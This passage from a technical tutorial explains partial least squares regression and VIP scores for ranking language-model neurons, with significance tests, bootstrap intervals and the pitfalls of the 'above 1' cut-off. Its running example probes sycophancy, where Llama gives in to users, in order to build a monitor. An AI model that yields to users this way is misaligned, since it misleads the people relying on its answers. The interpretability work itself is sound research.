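The factor in front is the same for every neuron, so it disappears when $\mathbf{w}_1$ is scaled to length 1. The first weight vector is therefore the difference between the two class means, scaled to length 1. Suppose Llama gives in on a quarter of the 2,880 texts, and a standardised neuron averages 0.6 on those texts and −0.2 on the rest. Its entry before scaling is 540 × 0.8 = 432, and a neuron with half the difference gets half the weight.

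Graded labels have no classes to compare, but each neuron's entry is still its covariance with the label. If every neuron has a standard deviation of 1, this covariance is proportional to the neuron's correlation with the label. A one-component fit on standardised neurons therefore ranks them by absolute correlation with the label, which can be computed without PLS. PLS adds something beyond these correlations only from the second component on.

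### How later components move towards least squares

A two-neuron example from Lenartowicz and Plisiecki illustrates what the second component does. Both neurons have variance 1, their correlation is 0.5, and the label equals the first neuron's activation plus noise. The second neuron has no effect of its own, but its covariance with the label is 0.5 because it is correlated with the first. The first weight vector is therefore proportional to $(1, 0.5)$, and the one-component fit gives the neurons coefficients of 0.71 and 0.36.

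After deflation, the remaining covariances with the label are 0.11 for the first neuron and −0.21 for the second, so $\mathbf{w}_2$ is proportional to $(1, -2)$. Adding the second component gives coefficients of exactly $(1, 0)$, the least-squares answer. The second component corrects the mistake in the first, so it would be wrong to read it as another concept that the model represents.

The general statement is that the first $K$ weight vectors span the same space as

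$$\mathbf{X}^\top\mathbf{y},\quad (\mathbf{X}^\top\mathbf{X})\,\mathbf{X}^\top\mathbf{y},\quad \dots,\quad (\mathbf{X}^\top\mathbf{X})^{K-1}\mathbf{X}^\top\mathbf{y},$$

which mathematicians call a Krylov subspace. $\mathbf{X}^\top\mathbf{X}$ records how the neurons covary with each other, so each further component takes more of those relationships into account. PLS with $K$ components is the least-squares fit among coefficient vectors inside this space. As the space grows, the fit approaches unrestricted least squares, and how fast it does so depends on the correlations among the neurons. In a simulation with 4,000 words and 300-dimensional word embeddings (fixed vectors that represent word meanings), Lenartowicz and Plisiecki found that the alignment between the PLS coefficients and the least-squares ones rose from about 0.69 with one component to at least 0.98 with ten.

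In another simulation they planted a second variable, a suppressor, which improves predictions by correcting the main one. They rotated the components to make them easier to interpret, then looked for the suppressor in the second component. The rotated component had cosines of only 0.04 to 0.29 with the suppressor, although it correlated with the label and passed a significance test in 80 to 100% of runs. A component can therefore be statistically significant without matching any variable the researcher would recognise.

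When neurons outnumber texts, fitting PLS with the maximum number of components gives weights that reproduce every training label, including the noise. The number of components controls overfitting, and a sensible choice is far below the maximum.

### Principal components, ridge and logistic probes

Principal component analysis (PCA) also builds weighted sums, but it finds the directions in which the activations vary most, without using the label. If the texts differ most in subject matter, the leading components describe subject matter, and sycophancy may not appear until a much later component, such as the fortieth.

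How much PLS gains over PCA by using the label depends on how much of the variance the concept accounts for. In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) gave models sentences such as "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M" and studied how they track which item is in which box. The order in which the boxes appeared dominated the activations. The first PCA component and the first PLS component both predicted that order almost perfectly, so the label hardly helped. They used the PCA direction for most of their experiments, and moving Box Z's activation along it made Llama 2 7B answer "stone" and then "map" instead of "coffee". PLS has a clear advantage for facts about people and places, where it needs between 2 and 17 components and earlier work with PCA had used 50 to 100.

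Ridge regression keeps every direction but adds a penalty $\lambda\|\boldsymbol{\beta}\|^2$ on large coefficients. Along a principal direction with variance $d^2$, it multiplies the least-squares coefficient by $d^2/(d^2+\lambda)$, which is always below 1. PLS shrinks less evenly. In the two-neuron example, the principal directions are the sum of the neurons, with variance 1.5, and their difference, with variance 0.5. One PLS component multiplies the coefficients along them by 1.07 and 0.36, which slightly enlarges the first. Ridge with $\lambda = 0.5$ would multiply them by 0.75 and 0.5.

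A logistic probe models the probability of a yes/no label. When there are far more neurons than texts, some set of weights nearly always separates the two classes perfectly. Scaling those weights up then always improves the fit, so without a penalty they grow indefinitely. Logistic probes on activations therefore need a penalty too, and the ranking of neurons depends on its strength.

| Method | What the researcher sets | Strictest setting | Loosest setting |
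|---|---|---|---|
| PCA, then regression | Number of components | Direction of largest variance, whatever the label | Exact fit to the training labels |
| Ridge | Penalty | Weights approach $\mathbf{X}^\top\mathbf{y}$ | Exact fit to the training labels |
| Logistic probe with a squared penalty | Penalty | Weights approach $\mathbf{X}^\top\mathbf{y}$ | Perfect separation of the classes |
| PLS | Number of components | Weights equal $\mathbf{X}^\top\mathbf{y}$ | Exact fit to the training labels |

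For a yes/no label, one-component PLS, heavily penalised ridge and a heavily penalised logistic probe all rank neurons by the difference of class means (third column of the table). If a researcher fits all three and finds the same top neurons, the agreement adds no evidence beyond what one of the methods provides.

### What PLS has found inside language models

The most detailed use of PLS on a language model is in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (Heinzerling and Inui, 2024). Heinzerling and Inui asked whether a model that knows when Karl Popper was born also represents the year as a position along some direction in its activations. The models are old now, but the experiment is similar in form to the sycophancy example.

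They chose six properties from the database Wikidata and sampled 1,000 well-known entities for each. For every entity they asked a question such as "In what year was Karl Popper born?" and recorded the residual stream at the last token of the name, about 30% of the way through the network. In Llama 2 13B this gives a table of 1,000 rows and 5,120 columns for each property. The label was the number the model gave as its answer, whether or not it was correct. They measured fit by $R^2$, the share of label variance the regression explains, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the mean.

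| Property (Llama 2 13B) | Best $R^2$ | Components at the best $R^2$ | Components for 95% of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 0.91 | 7 | 4 |
| Death year | 0.84 | 12 | 4 |
| Latitude | 0.82 | 10 | 5 |
| Longitude | 0.79 | 17 | 6 |
| Population | 0.79 | 5 | 4 |
| Elevation | 0.43 | 3 | 2 |

Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Falcon 7B gave broadly similar results. Elevation was the hardest property to predict in all of them, with an $R^2$ between 0.23 and 0.43. As controls, Heinzerling and Inui shuffled the labels and, separately, replaced the activations with random vectors, and neither change produced useful predictions. They needed these controls because, with five times as many coordinates as entities, a regression can fit any labels on its own training data. The controls don't show that the components represent birth year itself, since a person's nationality or profession may also help to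 predict it.

To test whether the model uses these directions, the researchers added multiples of a component's direction to the activations around the name and recorded the new answer. They used Spearman's rank correlation to measure how regularly the answer changed. The correlation is 1 if a larger multiple always gives a later year. Without any change to its activations, Llama 2 13B correctly gives Karl Popper's birth year as 1902.

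| Component | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at the largest positive push | 1941 | 1955 | 1980 | 1980 | 2012 | 1929 |
| Answer at the largest negative push | 1815 | 1902 | 1902 | 1858 | 1880 | 1906 |
| Rank correlation of push and answer | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.39 |

The fifth component had the most regular effect, although PLS extracts components in order of their covariance with the label. The first component was more erratic. Medium negative pushes changed the answer to 1619, and larger ones brought it back to the nineteenth century. This test covers one person and one question, so it is weak evidence about the exact order of the components. It is still a reason for caution with VIP scores, because the components that explain the most label variance have the most influence on them but may not have the most regular effect on the answer.

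Averages over 100 new entities show the same pattern, with rank correlations of 0.84 for birth year, 0.65 for population and 0.55 for longitude. For elevation the correlation was 0.88, even though PLS could explain less than half of the variance in elevation. How well a component predicts an answer seems to be a poor guide to how reliably it controls that answer. A high rank correlation also doesn't guarantee sensible answers. For the German town of Zittau it was 0.98, but the model's answers for the town's population rose from 40,000 to 7.5 billion.

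The directions were also not specific to single properties. In Llama 2 13B, pushing along a property's direction changed that property with an average rank correlation of 0.85, but it also changed unrelated properties with an average of 0.58. In Llama 2 7B, the averages were 0.65 and 0.53. Some overlap is natural, because people born later usually die later. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that PLS partly found a general sense of large and small numbers that several properties share. A component fitted to sycophancy could similarly pick up something more general, such as a tendency to choose the option mentioned last in the prompt.

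*The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up, tested whether models use the same directions in comparisons, with questions such as "Was Cristiano born before Messi?" With five components, $R^2$ was above 0.8 for birth year, death year and latitude in Llama 3 8B, and for birth year in Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. Adding the first component's direction at the second name changed more yes/no answers than adding a random direction did. The gap was smaller for latitude, where the model had answered only 56% of comparisons correctly before the intervention. The measure counts every changed answer, including those that changed the wrong way, so it's weaker evidence than the sequence of birth years.

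These studies all used PLS to find directions in the residual stream, not to rank individual units. Their tables had at most about five columns per row, compared with 80 in the sycophancy example.

### Choosing the number of components

The usual way to choose the number of components is to fit a model with one component, then two, and so on, and compare their predictions on texts outside the training set. For sycophancy, this means about ten fits on the 720 training questions and a comparison on the 240 validation questions. A common refinement, the one-standard-error rule, is to use the smallest number of components whose score is within one standard error of the best, since differences that small are probably due to chance.

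Whether a component predicts anything is a separate question. The widely used PLS function in the Python library scikit-learn has no significance test, and the established permutation test requires hundreds or thousands of refits. In September 2026, Lenartowicz and Plisiecki proposed two tests that require less computation.

The faster one splits the texts into random halves $J$ times. For each split, it fits one component on the first half, predicts the labels of the second half, and records the correlation $r_j$ between predicted and actual labels. It converts each correlation to $z_j = \operatorname{arctanh}(r_j)$, which is closer to normally distributed, and computes

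$$t = \frac{\bar{z}}{S\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{J} + \dfrac{n_2}{n_1}}},$$

where $\bar{z}$ and $S$ are the mean and standard deviation of the $z_j$, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the sizes of the training and test halves. The result is compared with a $t$ distribution with $J-1$ degrees of freedom. An ordinary $t$-test would have only $1/J$ under the root, as if the splits were independent experiments. They aren't, because they all reuse the same texts. With 50 splits, a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the ordinary formula gives 42 and the corrected one 5.9. On one set of near-infrared spectra with no real signal, the uncorrected test produced false positives 30% of the time.

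The corrected test needs at least 25 texts and a stable rank of at least 3. The stable rank is the total variance of the standardised table divided by the variance along its first principal component, so a stable rank of at least 3 means that no direction holds more than a third of the variance. If one direction dominates, PLS can return only that direction or its opposite. All the splits then give nearly the same correlation, which breaks the assumption behind the correction. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki simulated 25 kinds of data with no signal, 5,000 times each. Every case in which the false-positive rate drifted from its nominal 5% or 10% failed at least one of the two conditions. They advise against using the fast test at the 1% level.

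If the data fail either condition, a permutation test takes over. It keeps the splits fixed, shuffles the labels, and recomputes $\bar{z}$ with the same shuffled labels in every split. After $B$ shuffles, the $p$-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffles with } \bar{z} \text{ at least as large as the real one}}{B+1}.$$

This test makes no assumption about normality or sample size. It also takes little extra computation for wide tables, because a one-component prediction is a linear function of the training labels and a shuffle requires no new fit. With 200 rows and 20,000 columns, it took 1.15 times as long as the fast test, and the difference shrinks as the number of columns grows. With 229,376 neurons, there is little reason to use another test.

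However, both tests assume that the rows are independent, and the sycophancy table's rows are not, since each question contributes four texts. One remedy is to keep all four texts in the same half of every split and to shuffle whole questions, so that each question receives another question's four labels. If those labels stay in the same order, the shuffled data also retain any effect of tentative or firm wording. A small $p$-value then means that the neurons predict something beyond the wording. This remedy is an inference from how the test works, and Lenartowicz and Plisiecki did not try it.

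The researcher tests the components in order, deflating after each one that passes and stopping at the first failure. Because the order is fixed in advance, the chance of accepting any useless component stays at the chosen level as long as each test is valid. The proof of this covers a version with one split and deflation on the training half only. For repeated splits, the evidence comes from simulations, in which the rate of accepting a component beyond the planted signal was at most 4.9% at the 5% level. The permutation test is exact only for the first component.

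With enough data, almost any improvement becomes statistically significant. On emotional ratings of 13,365 English words, $R^2$ was nearly flat after the second component (0.601, 0.619, 0.625), yet the third and fourth components were still significant in the corrected test ($p \approx 10^{-24}$ and $p \approx 10^{-11}$). A selection rule would stop at two. For a ranking, the smaller number is probably safer, because each additional component changes every unit's weights while improving prediction only slightly.

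Lenartowicz and Plisiecki ran these tests on simulated data, word embeddings and two sets of near-infrared spectra, but not on the hidden states of a neural network or on SAE features. The permutation argument should still apply to activations, because it depends only on the rows being independent. The thresholds for the fast test are empirical and might not hold for activations.

### Equal predictions from different weights

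Predictions depend only on the space that the components span. Let $\mathbf{T}$ be the matrix of scores, $\mathbf{b}$ the coefficients from regressing the label on them, and $\mathbf{Q}$ any rotation. A regression on the rotated scores $\mathbf{T}\mathbf{Q}$ has coefficients $\mathbf{Q}^\top\mathbf{b}$, so it predicts

$$\mathbf{T}\mathbf{Q}\,\mathbf{Q}^\top\mathbf{b} = \mathbf{T}\mathbf{b},$$

exactly as before. Researchers can therefore rotate the components to make them easier to read, for instance so that each relies on few units, without changing any test of the whole model. But a rotated component has no $p$-value of its own. The step-by-step tests apply only to the components in the order PLS extracted them.

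Rotating the components leaves the fitted model's predictions unchanged but can change the ranking of neurons. VIP scores combine the weight each component gives a neuron with the label variance that component explains, and rotation changes both.

PLS without standardisation gives the same scores and predictions if we replace the neurons with rotated mixtures of them, because $\mathbf{X}^\top\mathbf{y}$ rotates along with the columns. Good predictions are therefore no evidence that single neurons are the right units to rank. That evidence has to come from the nonlinearity in the MLP or from interventions.

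### When there are too many columns

Léger and Chatelain (2025), in *High-Dimensional Partial Least Squares*, worked out what PLS does when tables are wide and noisy. They assumed that two large tables, $\mathbf{X}$ and $\mathbf{Y}$, each contain structure shared by both, structure private to that table, and random noise. PLS should find only the shared structure, and without noise it does, because private structure in one table doesn't covary with anything in the other.

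With noise, strong private structure in $\mathbf{X}$ can covary with the noise in $\mathbf{Y}$ by chance, and PLS reports it as a leading direction. This happens once its strength exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the largest root of

$$\lambda^3 - (\beta_p\beta_q + \beta_p + \beta_q)\lambda - 2\beta_p\beta_q = 0,$$

where $\beta_p$ and $\beta_q$ are the numbers of rows per column in the two tables. Strength here means the variance of the private structure along a direction, summed over rows and divided by the number of columns, with noise of variance 1. If both tables are square, the equation becomes $\lambda^3 - 3\lambda - 2 = 0$ and $\tau$ is 2.

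The theory predicts two other errors. A shared component that matches only partly between the tables can appear twice, and in one simulation two true components produced three apparent ones. The directions that PLS recovers are also tilted away from the true ones, even when the match is perfect, and the tilt disappears only for very strong signals or in special cases. Whenever PCA on the separate tables detects all the shared components, PLS detects them too and separates them more clearly from the noise, so switching to PCA would not help.

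These results assume that both tables grow wider together. With a single label, $\mathbf{Y}$ has one column, and Léger and Chatelain state that this case lies outside their theory. A rough calculation suggests a related problem. A neuron unrelated to the label still has a chance correlation with it, typically around $1/\sqrt{n}$. The squares of these correlations sum to about $p/n$ over all neurons, which is 80 for 229,376 neurons and 2,880 independent texts. If 200 neurons really track sycophancy, each with a correlation of 0.3, their squared correlations sum to only 18, so less than a fifth of the first weight vector's squared length would come from relevant neurons. If texts from the same question are so alike that only the 720 questions count as independent, the share drops to about 5%.

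The top of the ranking would be more reliable than the weight vector as a whole. If the irrelevant neurons were independent of each other, the largest chance correlation among them would be about 0.09 with 2,880 texts and 0.17 with 720, well below 0.3. But with 720 questions, a neuron with a true correlation of 0.1 would not stand out from the irrelevant ones. Real neurons are also correlated with each other. If thousands of them respond to the subject of the question, and Llama happens to give in slightly more often on chemistry in this sample, they will all move up the ranking.

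More data doesn't help if the label is correlated with something else by design. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this on image classifiers in *ICON decomposition*. They trained a skin-cancer model on images that never contained a certain microscope artefact, so the model could not have learned to rely on it. They then tested the model on sets of images in which the correlation between the artefact and melanoma increased from 0.30 to 0.94. A linear probe attributed up to 12% of the total importance to the artefact, although the model had not changed.

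Rane and colleagues' method uses PLS to fit all the candidate concepts and the outcome together. When several of them could explain the same variance, it assigns that variance to the strongest. With this method, the artefact's share stayed below 1% in the last two layers. The method outputs a share for each concept rather than a ranking of units, and they did not test it on language models. For a single label, a simpler precaution is to regress the label on the known confounders, such as firm wording and subject, and then fit PLS to the residuals.

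## Scoring each unit by variable importance

PLS gives every neuron one weight per component, so a fit with three components contains three different rankings. Variable importance in projection (VIP) merges them into one score per unit. The method comes from chemometrics, the statistics of chemical measurements, where researchers use it to find the few points in a spectrum that indicate a compound. Martin and Govaerts (2019), in *Feature Selection in metabolomics with PLS-derived methods*, give a formula equivalent to

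$$\mathrm{VIP}_j = \sqrt{\,p\;\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} SS_k\, w_{jk}^2}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} SS_k}}\,.$$

Here $p$ is the number of units and $K$ is the number of components. The weight $w_{jk}$ is unit $j$'s entry in the weight vector $\mathbf{w}_k$, which has length 1. $SS_k = q_k^2\|\mathbf{t}_k\|^2$ is the label variance that component $k$ explains, written as a sum of squares.

Because $\mathbf{w}_k$ has length 1, its squared entries add up to 1, and $w_{jk}^2$ is unit $j$'s share of component $k$. VIP averages these shares over the components, giving more influence to components that explain more of the label. The factor $p$ sets the scale. Averaging the squared scores over all units gives

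$$\frac{1}{p}\sum_{j=1}^{p}\mathrm{VIP}_j^2 = \frac{\sum_k SS_k \sum_j w_{jk}^2}{\sum_k SS_k} = \frac{\sum_k SS_k}{\sum_k SS_k} = 1.$$

The squares of the VIP scores average 1, so if all units contributed equally, each would score exactly 1. The plain average is below 1 whenever the scores differ, although *Migrating from partial least squares discriminant analysis to artificial neural networks* gives it as 1.

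The scores describe each neuron's share of what the model explains, even if the model explains very little. A fit that predicts nothing on new texts still has scores with a mean square of 1. A large $SS_k$ doesn't rule this out, because it is computed from the training texts. With 229,376 uncorrelated neurons and 2,880 training texts, a single component would explain about 99% of the variance of randomly shuffled labels. The researcher has to check that the components predict held-out labels before interpreting the scores.

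### An example with four units

Suppose a PLS fit on four standardised units has two components. The first has weights $\mathbf{w}_1 = (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0)$ and explains 60% of the label variance. The second has weights $\mathbf{w}_2 = (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8)$ and explains another 20%. For unit 1,

$$\mathrm{VIP}_1 = \sqrt{4\times\frac{0.6\times 0.64 + 0.2\times 0}{0.8}} = \sqrt{1.92} = 1.39.$$

| Unit | Correlation with the label | VIP, one component | VIP, two components |
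|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 1.60 | 1.39 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 1.20 | 1.04 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |

The first weight vector is proportional to the units' covariances with the label, and it gives units 3 and 4 zero weight, so neither unit correlates with the label. They still receive a score because they cancel noise in units 1 and 2. Let $s = 0.8x_1 + 0.6x_2$ be the first component's score, and let $u = 0.6x_3 + 0.8x_4$. For example, $s$ might be high both when Llama gives in to the user and when the question is about chemistry, while $u$ is low on chemistry questions and otherwise unrelated to giving in. Then $s$ and $u$ correlate negatively, say at −0.5, and both have variance 1 if the units within each sum are uncorrelated. Adding half of $u$ to $s$ cancels some of the chemistry signal, which reduces the variance from 1 to 0.75 but leaves the covariance with the label unchanged.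 The explained share therefore rises from 0.6 to 0.6/0.75 = 0.8, and this increase is the extra 20% that the second component contributes.

Martin and Govaerts call such links compensation correlations. They matter for predicting sycophancy, since a monitor without units 3 and 4 would explain 60% of the variance instead of 80%. But unit 4's score of 0.80 would mislead someone looking for neurons that respond to sycophancy.

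The scores also depend on which weights the software returns. NIPALS, the algorithm described earlier, computes each weight vector from the deflated activations. SIMPLS, a common alternative, gives the same predictions for a single label, but its weights apply to the original activations. Using SIMPLS weights in the formula, after scaling them to length 1, changes the four scores to 1.43, 1.07, 0.54 and 0.72. The order stays the same in this example but may change in others. In scikit-learn, the NIPALS weights are in `x_weights_`, and the weights for the original activations are in `x_rotations_`.

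### With one component, VIP is a correlation ranking

If $K = 1$, $SS_1$ cancels and $\mathrm{VIP}_j = \sqrt{p}\,|w_{j1}|$. For standardised units, $w_{j1}$ is proportional to the unit's correlation $r_j$ with the label, so

$$\mathrm{VIP}_j = \frac{|r_j|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{p}\sum_i r_i^2}}\,.$$

A unit's VIP score is its absolute correlation, $|r_j|$, divided by the root mean square of all the units' correlations. The denominator is the same for every unit, so ranking by VIP gives the same order as ranking by absolute correlation. With a yes/no label, ranking by the absolute value of $t$ from a two-sample $t$-test with pooled variance also gives this order, because that value increases with $|r_j|$.

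Even without an exact match, VIP and the $t$-test can produce nearly the same list. *Performance of variable selection methods using stability-based selection* compared several ways of picking out compounds that differ between two groups. VIP and the $t$-test each selected 17 compounds, and 16 of them were the same. Both methods had a sensitivity of 0.875 and wrongly included 17% of the irrelevant compounds. It's therefore fair to read a one-component VIP ranking for a language model as a list of the neurons that correlate most with the label.

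### The "above 1" rule

Many researchers treat a variable as important if its VIP score is above 1. Since the mean square of the VIP scores is 1, this rule selects units that contribute more than average to the model. Ryan, Glonek and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing functional connectomics using Riemannian partial least squares*, point out that this reasoning is mathematical, not statistical. A unit's score can be above average without being higher than chance would produce.

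Shuffling the labels among the texts shows how many units pass the threshold of 1 by chance. With one component and many uncorrelated, standardised units, each correlation $r_j$ is then approximately normal with mean 0 and variance $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of texts. The root mean square of the correlations is about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so $\mathrm{VIP}_j$ is about $\sqrt{n}\,|r_j|$, the absolute value of a standard normal variable. This exceeds 1 with a probability of 31.7%, so about a third of the units pass although none is related to the label. The proportion doesn't depend on $n$, so collecting more texts doesn't reduce it.

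For the 229,376 neurons in the sycophancy example, the expected numbers are as follows.

| Cut-off for VIP | Share of irrelevant units above it | Neurons out of 229,376 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.7% | 72,800 |
| 2 | 4.6% | 10,400 |
| 3 | 0.27% | 620 |
| 4 | 0.006% | 15 |
| 5 | 0.00006% | 0.1 |

The rule also fails when there is a real signal. Suppose again that 200 neurons each correlate with sycophancy at 0.3 and the rest are irrelevant and uncorrelated. With 2,880 independent texts, the 200 relevant neurons score about 14.5, far above the rest, so the ranking correctly puts them first. But about 61,000 irrelevant neurons still score above 1, so the rule selects them too.

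There is evidence for the rule, though. Martin and Govaerts tested it on 960 spectra of rat urine, each with 500 measured points, after half of the spectra had been artificially changed at 46 known points. Across different sample sizes and noise levels, VIP with a threshold of 1 performed better overall than $t$-tests, regression coefficients and several variants of PLS. In simulations from *Variable selection in multi-block regression*, by Biancolillo, Liland and colleagues, VIP excluded all the pure noise variables.

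The share of relevant variables probably explains the difference. In the urine data, 46 of the 500 points (9%) were relevant. If all 46 correlated with the class at 0.3 across the 960 spectra, they would raise the root mean square correlation to about 0.096, three times a typical chance correlation. Only one or two of the 454 irrelevant points would then score above 1. In the sycophancy example, fewer than one neuron in a thousand is relevant, so chance correlations determine the average.

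*Breath analysis by ultra-sensitive broadband laser spectroscopy detects SARS-CoV-2 infection* (Liang, Chan and colleagues, 2022) used a table closer in shape to activations, with 14,836 light frequencies for 170 people. The model distinguished infected from uninfected people with an AUROC of 0.849. But the frequencies with a VIP score above 1 were spread almost evenly over the whole spectrum, so the threshold did little to narrow down where the signal was. A second model used 16 known molecules instead of frequencies, and six of them scored above 1. About five of 16 uncorrelated variables would do so by chance alone. The six may well be informative, since this model also predicted infection (AUROC 0.769), but scoring above 1 is little extra evidence that they are.

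Chemometricians have long treated the cut-off as adjustable. Chong and Jun ran 10,800 simulations for *Performance of some variable selection methods when multicollinearity is present* (2005), partly to find a better cut-off than a fixed convention. They varied the share of relevant variables, their correlations, their coefficients and the noise. The manual for a widely used R package, *Variable Selection in Partial Least Squares* (Liland, 2025), lists default cut-offs of 1 for one elimination procedure and 0.5 for another.

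### What correlated and unscaled units do to the scores

VIP gives exact copies of a unit equal scores, whereas a method such as the lasso, which sets most coefficients to zero, may keep one copy and drop the others. But adding copies changes the scores of other units. If the four-unit example contained unit 1 three times, the one-component score of each copy would be 1.30 instead of 1.60, and unit 2 would drop from 1.20 to 0.97. Unit 2 would then fail the "above 1" rule, although neither its activations nor its correlation with the label had changed. *Spatial niche differentiation and key driving factors of dominant benthic macroinvertebrates*, an ecological study, is therefore only partly right to describe VIP as insensitive to correlations among the variables.

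Adding four units that have no correlation with the label has the opposite effect, raising the scores of units 1 and 2 to 2.26 and 1.70. A neuron's score would therefore tend to rise if the researcher included more layers whose neurons are uncorrelated with sycophancy. For similar reasons, *Reactor-Grade Non-Additive Polypropylene Architecture Defines the Physicochemical Limits of Melt Flow Index*, a study of plastics production, uses VIP only to rank variables within one model and does not compare the sizes of scores between models. The same caution applies to comparing scores from two checkpoints or two sets of texts.

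VIP can also keep a unit that has no effect of its own, such as the second neuron in the earlier two-neuron example. The two neurons score 1.26 and 0.63 with one component and 1.21 and 0.73 with two, so the second neuron's score rises even though its coefficient drops to zero. This happens because VIP squares the weights, so the large negative weight in the second component that cancels the neuron's coefficient also raises its score.

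Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose of the list. Martin and Govaerts distinguish finding the smallest set of variables that predicts well from finding all variables related to the outcome. VIP suits the second purpose. If a researcher wants twenty neurons for a monitor, the top twenty may all carry nearly the same signal, and a less repetitive list could predict better.

Scale has a simpler effect: between units that correlate equally with the label, the one with the larger standard deviation scores higher. If a table has just two such units and one has ten times the standard deviation of the other, their one-component scores are 1.41 and 0.14. After standardisation, both are 1. Martin and Govaerts mention dependence on scale as a drawback of ranking by regression coefficients, but VIP has the same problem because it uses the weights. In *DSC curve fingerprints directly encode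 mechanical properties of aluminum alloys*, Pichlmann, Studer and colleagues (2026) standardised their 1,061 variables for this kind of analysis. Each variable was the heat flow into or out of an aluminium sample at one temperature, and the labels were strength and ductility. The most important region was 230 to 270 °C, where the particles that harden these alloys form, so in that case the top of the ranking agreed with known physics.

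When one fit includes several labels, $SS_k$ adds up the variance explained in all of them, so the score does not show which label a variable helps to predict. Ryan and colleagues report this difficulty with age, sex and diagnosis. Someone interested in both sycophancy and uncertainty should fit them separately.

### Permutation tests

A permutation test compares each variable's score with the scores from shuffled data instead of with the fixed threshold. Ryan and colleagues used one on brain scans, where the variables were the strengths of the connections between pairs of brain regions and the labels included age and a diagnosis of schizophrenia or autism. For each connection, they shuffled its values across people 200 times, refitted the model each time, and recorded how often the shuffled score was higher than the real one. They then adjusted the $p$-values to keep the false discovery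 rate to 5%, meaning that at most 5% of the connections that pass are expected to be false positives. After this adjustment, 45 connections passed in the schizophrenia data and 208 in the autism data.

Two hundred shuffles are too few for this many tests. With 39 brain regions there are 741 connections, and 45 of them can pass the usual correction only if their $p$-values are at most 0.05 × 45/741 = 0.003. With the permutation formula given earlier, 200 shuffles cannot give a $p$-value below 1/201, or 0.005. Ryan and colleagues leave out the 1 that this formula adds to both counts, so a $p$-value can be zero, and it must have been zero for all 45 connections. None would have passed with the earlier formula. The connections may still be real, but showing that would take more shuffles.

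The problem is much worse for neurons. For 200 of 229,376 neurons to pass at the same false discovery rate, they need $p$-values of about 0.00004, which requires at least 23,000 shuffles. Shuffling one neuron at a time would also require a refit for every neuron in every round.

Shuffling the labels is faster. It provides a comparison for all neurons at once and preserves the correlations among them. For each shuffle, the researcher records only the highest score among all neurons. A neuron passes if its real score exceeds 95% of these maxima, which limits the chance of even one false positive to 5%. About 1,000 shuffles are enough, and with one component they can all be computed in a single large matrix multiplication. As in the tests of whole components, the researcher should shuffle whole questions.

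For uncorrelated neurons, this cut-off would be close to 5.2 on the VIP scale. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.10 if all 2,880 texts count as independent, or 0.19 if only the 720 questions do. The test would usually miss a neuron with a weaker true correlation. Testing the correlations themselves is slightly better than testing the VIP scores, because strong neurons raise the average in the real data but not in the shuffled data. This lowers the other neurons' real VIP scores and makes the VIP test too strict.

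*Transfer learning and wavelength selection method in NIR spectroscopy* describes another version, VIP-Boruta. This method adds a shuffled copy of every variable to the table, fits PLS to the result, and counts a hit for each real variable that scores higher than the best shuffled one. After many rounds, a binomial test is used to find the variables with more hits than expected. Adding the copies would double the sycophancy table to 458,752 columns. The shuffled copies are also uncorrelated with each other, unlike real neurons, so the threshold could be too low for a group of neurons that all respond to the subject of the question.

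Correcting for multiple tests can leave no significant results. In the comparison of compound lists above, no compound had an adjusted $p$-value below 0.05 for its VIP score, whereas the $t$-test with the same kind of adjustment found seven compounds and had a sensitivity of 0.75. An empty list may mean that the test lacks power, so it can still be worth intervening on the top-ranked units.

### Bootstrap intervals

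The bootstrap estimates how much a score would vary from sample to sample. The researcher draws a new set of texts from the original ones, with replacement, recomputes all the scores, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of a unit's scores form its interval. For the sycophancy data, the researcher should again draw whole questions.

Researchers often combine the bootstrap with the threshold of 1. *Isolating the white matter circuitry of the dorsal language stream*, a study of people with language problems after a stroke, drew 8,000 resamples and kept the connections whose mean score was above 1. But a study can draw many resamples from very little data. *The Chemical Constituents and Anti-Complement Activity of Seven Rhododendron Species* drew 5,000 from seven samples. Three of the eight chemical signals had mean scores above 1 (1.17, 1.10 and 1.03), and the standard deviation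 of the scores averaged 0.35. The paper describes these estimates as robust, but the highest score is only about half a standard deviation above the threshold.

An interval entirely above 1 is not enough either when there are many units. With shuffled labels and uncorrelated neurons, the highest of 229,376 scores would be about 4.6. Resampling doubles the noise variance of every correlation, which raises their root mean square by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, so the top neuron's bootstrap scores would centre on about 3.3, with an interval from 1.9 to 4.6. Around 170 irrelevant neurons would have intervals entirely above 1. The bootstrap measures the uncertainty of one neuron's score but does not account for the researcher having picked that neuron because its score was high.

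Boccard and Rudaz (2026), in *Assessing variable importance stability using resampling strategies to enhance model interpretability*, address this by combining the two approaches. They compute bootstrap scores for the real data and for permuted data, compare the two distributions, and summarize the result in a stability index. They report more stable lists than with established methods on a synthetic dataset and several real ones from metabolomics, the study of small molecules in living things.

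### Signs and the selectivity ratio

VIP scores have no sign because the formula squares the weights. A neuron that becomes more active when Llama gives in can therefore have the same score as one that becomes more active when it stands firm. Using the neurons requires knowing which is which, so researchers commonly report the PLS regression coefficient alongside the score. The coefficient's sign gives the direction of the effect with the other units held fixed.

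That direction can differ from the direction of the plain correlation. In the four-unit example, the coefficients are 0.83, 0.62, 0.31 and 0.41. Unit 4's coefficient is clearly positive, although its correlation with the label is zero. Reporting the correlation too makes such cases easy to spot.

The selectivity ratio excludes them from the ranking. The researcher computes the predicted label $\hat{\mathbf{y}}$ from all components, regresses each unit on it, and divides the variance that the regression explains by the variance left over. If $\rho_j$ is the correlation between unit $j$ and the predicted label, this equals

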